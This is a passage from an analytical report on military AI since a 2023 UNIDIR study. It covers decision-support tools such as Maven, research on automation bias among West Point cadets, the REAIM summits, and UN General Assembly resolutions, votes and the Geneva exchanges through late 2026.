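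Grand-Clément's point is about what people are able to do and Geiss's is about what is happening, so they do not quite contradict each other. Judging by the figures from DASH 2, an army could keep people formally in charge and still lose much of their judgement. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is roughly 300 options per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, and nobody can examine plans at that rate. A staff can slow down and give up much of the advantage, or it can let software draw up a shortlist. With a shortlist, a person still makes the choice, but only from the options the software has put forward.

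Competition makes it tempting to rely on the shortlist, because an army that stops to check its plans may fear an enemy that does not. Wood and colleagues expect similar pressure in air combat, where commanders may begin to see the human as a bottleneck. Grand-Clément's claim is therefore correct but not very reassuring, since the ability to slow down matters only if armed forces are willing to use it. Geiss's warning is a judgement about a trend and includes no figures for how long officers now spend on a decision.

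### Overreliance among cadets and civilians

Human control also depends on whether people question the advice they receive. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied automation bias, which is relying too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it without good reason. In an online experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

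The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The 702 had taken part in an identical experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

This result counts against the assumption that military users will simply defer to a machine, and it fits Grand-Clément's more careful remark that reactions may vary with age, background and military culture. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Nationality may also explain part of the difference, since the public sample covered nine countries. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. It could not show how using the same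 system every day for a year would affect an officer.

Too little trust in a system can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

Better software may make overreliance harder to avoid. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In DASH 3, operators who had been sceptical came to trust the tools as they used them. If 97 per cent of a tool's plans are viable, an officer may approve thirty good ones in a row and have little reason to check the next one closely, even though it may use the wrong sensor.

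## Military use of AI and UN decisions since the report (October 2023 to December 2026)

The United States and Israel carried out airstrikes on Iran from February to April 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, US forces used AI, through a program called the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets. Since the report came out in October 2023, the UN General Assembly has also begun discussing military AI separately from autonomous weapons. Support for those talks has grown, but the United States has gone from voting for them to staying away.

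### Maven in the strikes on Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find vehicles and other objects in drone video, because analysts could not watch all the footage. The American company Palantir supplies the current system, which combines images and other sensor data on one map and marks possible targets for officers to examine. Three of Grand-Clément's 18 tasks cover most of this: fusing ISR data (task 9), analysing it (task 10) and analysing targets (task 1). Choosing a weapon and estimating civilian harm (tasks 2 and 4) would normally come next, but the association's article does not mention Maven doing either in Iran.

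The article's author, Michael Klare, lists Maven among "automatic targeting systems", though he describes software that helps identify targets. He does not say how many targets the software proposed, how many officers rejected or how long they spent on each. The case therefore shows that AI had a part in choosing what to bomb, but not how good the software's proposals were or how carefully anyone checked them.

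### How the forecasts fared

Klare also reports that some armed forces use decision-support systems to recommend courses of action to combat commanders. Grand-Clément's experts had expected this by about 2035, so it happened at least nine years before that date. Sensor-data fusion has also moved towards the "common operating picture" they expected, although Maven's use in Iran does not show that it can combine data from every kind of sensor.

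In December 2025 the US Department of War also gave its military and civilian staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini, through a website called GenAI.mil. Staff can use the models for research and for drafting documents. Experts disagreed in 2023 about when AI could write reports, and those who expected it sooner appear to have been right. However, access to a chatbot is weaker evidence than Maven, because it does not show that a headquarters relies on the answers in an operation.

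There is less evidence on logistics. Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said in October 2026 that armed groups were already using AI for operational planning, execution and logistics, according to ABC News. He did not name any group or describe any system. If he is right, the least visible uses have spread beyond the governments that take part in UN talks. Armies may well use AI for supplies more than they publicise, but this is a guess. Maven and GenAI.mil also provide no evidence for or against two of the more ambitious forecasts, a quick legal assessment of a planned action and war games that AI designs and runs.

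Grand-Clément's experts were thus too cautious about planning and language. Her conclusion that near-term change would be gradual has held up less well. As she predicted, each of these capabilities builds on an earlier one, but together they can change how a headquarters works.

Maven also makes it harder to separate upstream tasks, such as fusing sensor data, from downstream ones, such as selecting a target. An officer may do both at the same screen within minutes. The officer formally selects the target, but from a shortlist generated by the software.

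Other writers draw the boundaries of decision support differently. Klare treats targeting systems such as Maven separately from the decision-support systems that recommend courses of action. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta define decision support as computerised tools designed to aid human decision-making, which would include both. Diplomats writing a rule for "decision support" would first have to settle whether the term covers targeting systems, or a government could argue that its system belonged in the other category.

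### REAIM after The Hague

At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action, but China did not. The Blueprint lists command and control, information management, logistics and training among the military activities that AI could transform. The examples the Dutch government gave before the first summit did not include logistics or training, so the agenda had widened to include all four areas in the UNIDIR report.

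The third summit, postponed from September 2025, met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), ties the degree of human involvement to the operational context, the function performed, the system's capabilities, and human factors such as training and fatigue. This partly answers Grand-Clément's question about how much control a "low-risk" task needs. The document also recommends that personnel help to develop and test systems, and have structured time to familiarise themselves with them before using them in operations. These are sensible remedies for overreliance and unexplained outputs, but they remain recommendations to governments.

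### Three resolutions in three years

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also took the subject to the General Assembly. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, traces their first resolution to the summit in The Hague. The two governments have proposed a new resolution every autumn since 2024.

| Resolution | Votes for, against and abstaining | Main new step |
|---|---|---|
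| 79/239, December 2024 | 159, 2, 5 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 80/58, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| Third text, October 2026 | 171 for, in the First Committee | A "structured dialogue" |

In resolution 79/239 (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024), the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and stressed "responsible application". It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than LAWS, which kept the new process from overlapping with the GGE's work.

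The figures for the first vote come from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague. Only Russia and North Korea voted against, according to Computable, while the United States voted in favour. A year later, Russia and Belarus restated their objections, which they said had not changed. Russia objected that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use". Belarus, which abstained, complained that the text did not clearly define its key concepts.

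### What states told the Secretary-General

Guterres published A/80/78, the report that states had asked for, in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request about autonomous weapons had drawn submissions from 73 states a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on weapons or are better able to address them. The difference supports Grand-Clément's view that other uses had received too little attention, but it may also mean that many governments considered those uses less urgent than weapons.

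The discussion had become as wide as Grand-Clément wanted, with states naming logistics, training and simulation, intelligence and cyber defence among the opportunities. But many said the risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force or other combat functions. The report's 11 priorities for future dialogue include AI that directly supports combat operations and the governance of data, but neither logistics nor training has its own entry.

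Guterres recommended that states take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also suggested that they develop regional transparency and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information to reduce mutual suspicion. He recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the discussion and weaken more inclusive efforts.

UNIDIR's road map of the same year, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, proposes steps at the national, regional and multilateral levels. This division is useful because a defence ministry can set its own rules for testing maintenance software, but one government acting alone cannot ease the fear that an enemy's AI will act faster than its own.

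### The objections to resolution 80/58

The second resolution went further than the first only in arranging a meeting. The Dutch delegate introduced it in the First Committee, where the Assembly's members discuss disarmament, and promised a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the states that voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

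The American reversal mattered most. The US delegate told the committee that the text risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and that it would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the new position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. States had agreed only to three days of talks, so the objection makes more sense as a warning about where such talks might lead than as a description of the resolution.

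Russia's delegate said the sponsors exaggerated the dangers, and argued that AI in weapon systems could reduce errors and miscalculation. Russia also opposed the role given to non-governmental organisations and the statement that human rights law applies.

Russia wanted states to hold the discussion at no extra cost in the UN Disarmament Commission, which already had emerging technologies on its agenda. The cost argument was weak, since the Secretariat's estimates for the Geneva meeting total about $78,000, mostly for interpretation and documents. Russia's stronger objection was that the sponsors had left the structure of the discussion and the status of its final report unclear. It feared a repeat of the May 2025 consultations on autonomous weapons, where, it said, a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions. Bruun and colleagues count 96 states at those consultations, about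 half the UN's membership.

Belarus likewise preferred existing bodies and named the GGE as well as the commission. The objectors' fear that a new forum would duplicate the weapons talks or draw attention from them is reasonable, particularly for small delegations that cannot attend everything. But the GGE's mandate is too narrow for most of the 18 tasks. The Disarmament Commission could discuss them, but it works by consensus, so any objector could block a recommendation. Bruun and colleagues suggest that meeting in Geneva, where the GGE also meets, might help diplomats avoid duplication.

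Several states supported the resolution with reservations. India (2025) voted for it but does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. Mexico objected that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" means before the members agreed on it, and regretted the sponsors' resistance to clear language on human control. It also worried that states already using military AI would shape the rules for those that do not. Egypt, part of a core group that worked on the draft with the sponsors, wanted stronger language on human control and more weight on risks than on opportunities.

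Iran, which abstained, shared the suspicion of the word "responsible" and called it premature to say that existing law fully applies to AI. It also said that a few countries must not monopolise the technology. When the committee voted on individual paragraphs, one on international law, including human rights law, drew the most abstentions, at 12. In that vote, 144 states supported keeping the paragraph and one opposed it.

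### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA (2026) planned the first session to provide a "shared baseline" by introducing the resolution and the Secretary-General's report. Over thirteen sessions, participants discussed the meaning of "AI in the military domain", the life cycle of AI systems, nuclear and cyber risks, escalation, and the gap between advanced militaries and other states. The United States did not attend. Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the field took no active part either, so the discussions lacked input from some of the best-informed users and suppliers.

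The proposed measures ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus, though they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. The lack of agreement is less surprising given that the programme set aside only one hour for normative proposals.

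In that hour Persi Paoli, who leads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, argued that states should build on the rules they have already developed for AI in general. Joris and colleagues, who work for the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, agree, and also argue that delegates concentrated on humanitarian law and treated data as a neutral technical input. They say that rights to privacy and non-discrimination apply when an army trains software on faces, movements and messages it gathered through mass surveillance, whether or not the system is ever used in a war.

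This is a stronger reason to look at upstream tasks than a general similarity to weapons, because the harm can occur when someone collects the data, long before any strike. It is also missing from Grand-Clément's list of challenges, which treats data mainly as a problem of quality. India and the United States reject the underlying legal claim as it applies to armed conflict, but their objection is weaker in peacetime, when armed forces do much of their buying, training and data collection.

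Joris and colleagues also point out that delegates said little about companies, which supply the models, computing power and maintenance. They want states to put human rights conditions into military contracts. Purchasing rules could cover maintenance and logistics software as easily as targeting software, and a government could adopt them without waiting for agreement at the UN.

GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) presents the exchanges as a possible start for one permanent forum on military AI and related issues. The obstacles it names are the patchwork of existing initiatives and the reluctance of great powers to make rules together. HCSS is less concerned about the patchwork and thinks that different forums can reinforce one another if someone coordinates them. Neither a single forum nor a coordinated set of forums would bring back a government that objects to UN involvement on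 principle.

### A structured dialogue and a separate UNIDIR forum

The First Committee approved the third Dutch and Korean resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The name suggests a more organised process than the June exchanges, though still short of negotiations. Its value will depend on how often participants meet, who may attend and whether they have to produce a text.

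Nguyen writes that the UN "has adopted" the resolution, but a committee vote is only a recommendation to the full Assembly. The Assembly was acting on the committee's texts in early December. 万 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology on 4 December, Beijing time. They do not mention the text on military AI, so their report is not evidence that the Assembly adopted it. A defeat would be surprising after 167 votes in favour the year before.

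The "new UN initiative" that the Associated Press reported on 20 October is a different project. It is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and others, which UNIDIR planned to launch two days later as part of the Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security it had set up that summer. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The Associated Press called it the first international forum for key players on the issue, which is somewhat overstated given the REAIM summits and the June exchanges.

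UNIDIR also planned voluntary guidelines for companies and a project on the misuse of AI by armed groups. The guidelines address one complaint by Joris and colleagues, but lack the binding duties they want. Geiss said all five major nuclear powers had funded the center. So the United States and Russia had voted against a UN process but still paid for UN research, perhaps because an institute cannot commit them to anything.

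Talks on autonomous weapons continued separately. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to develop rules by 2028, a weaker outcome than rights groups wanted.

### What can be traced to the 2023 report

Grand-Clément's report is most clearly linked to UNIDIR's later work. She co-wrote the 2024 paper on data and the 2025 road map, and Persi Paoli, the road map's lead author, brought UNIDIR's ideas to the June exchanges.

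The report's link to the resolutions is much weaker. When the Dutch and Korean delegates introduced the 2025 text, they mentioned the previous year's resolution, the Secretary-General's report and their consultations with other states, but not the UNIDIR report. The four areas in the Blueprint match those in the UNIDIR report, but armed forces commonly divide their work this way. Since the Netherlands also helped fund UNIDIR, the same Dutch policy may have influenced both the report and the resolutions.
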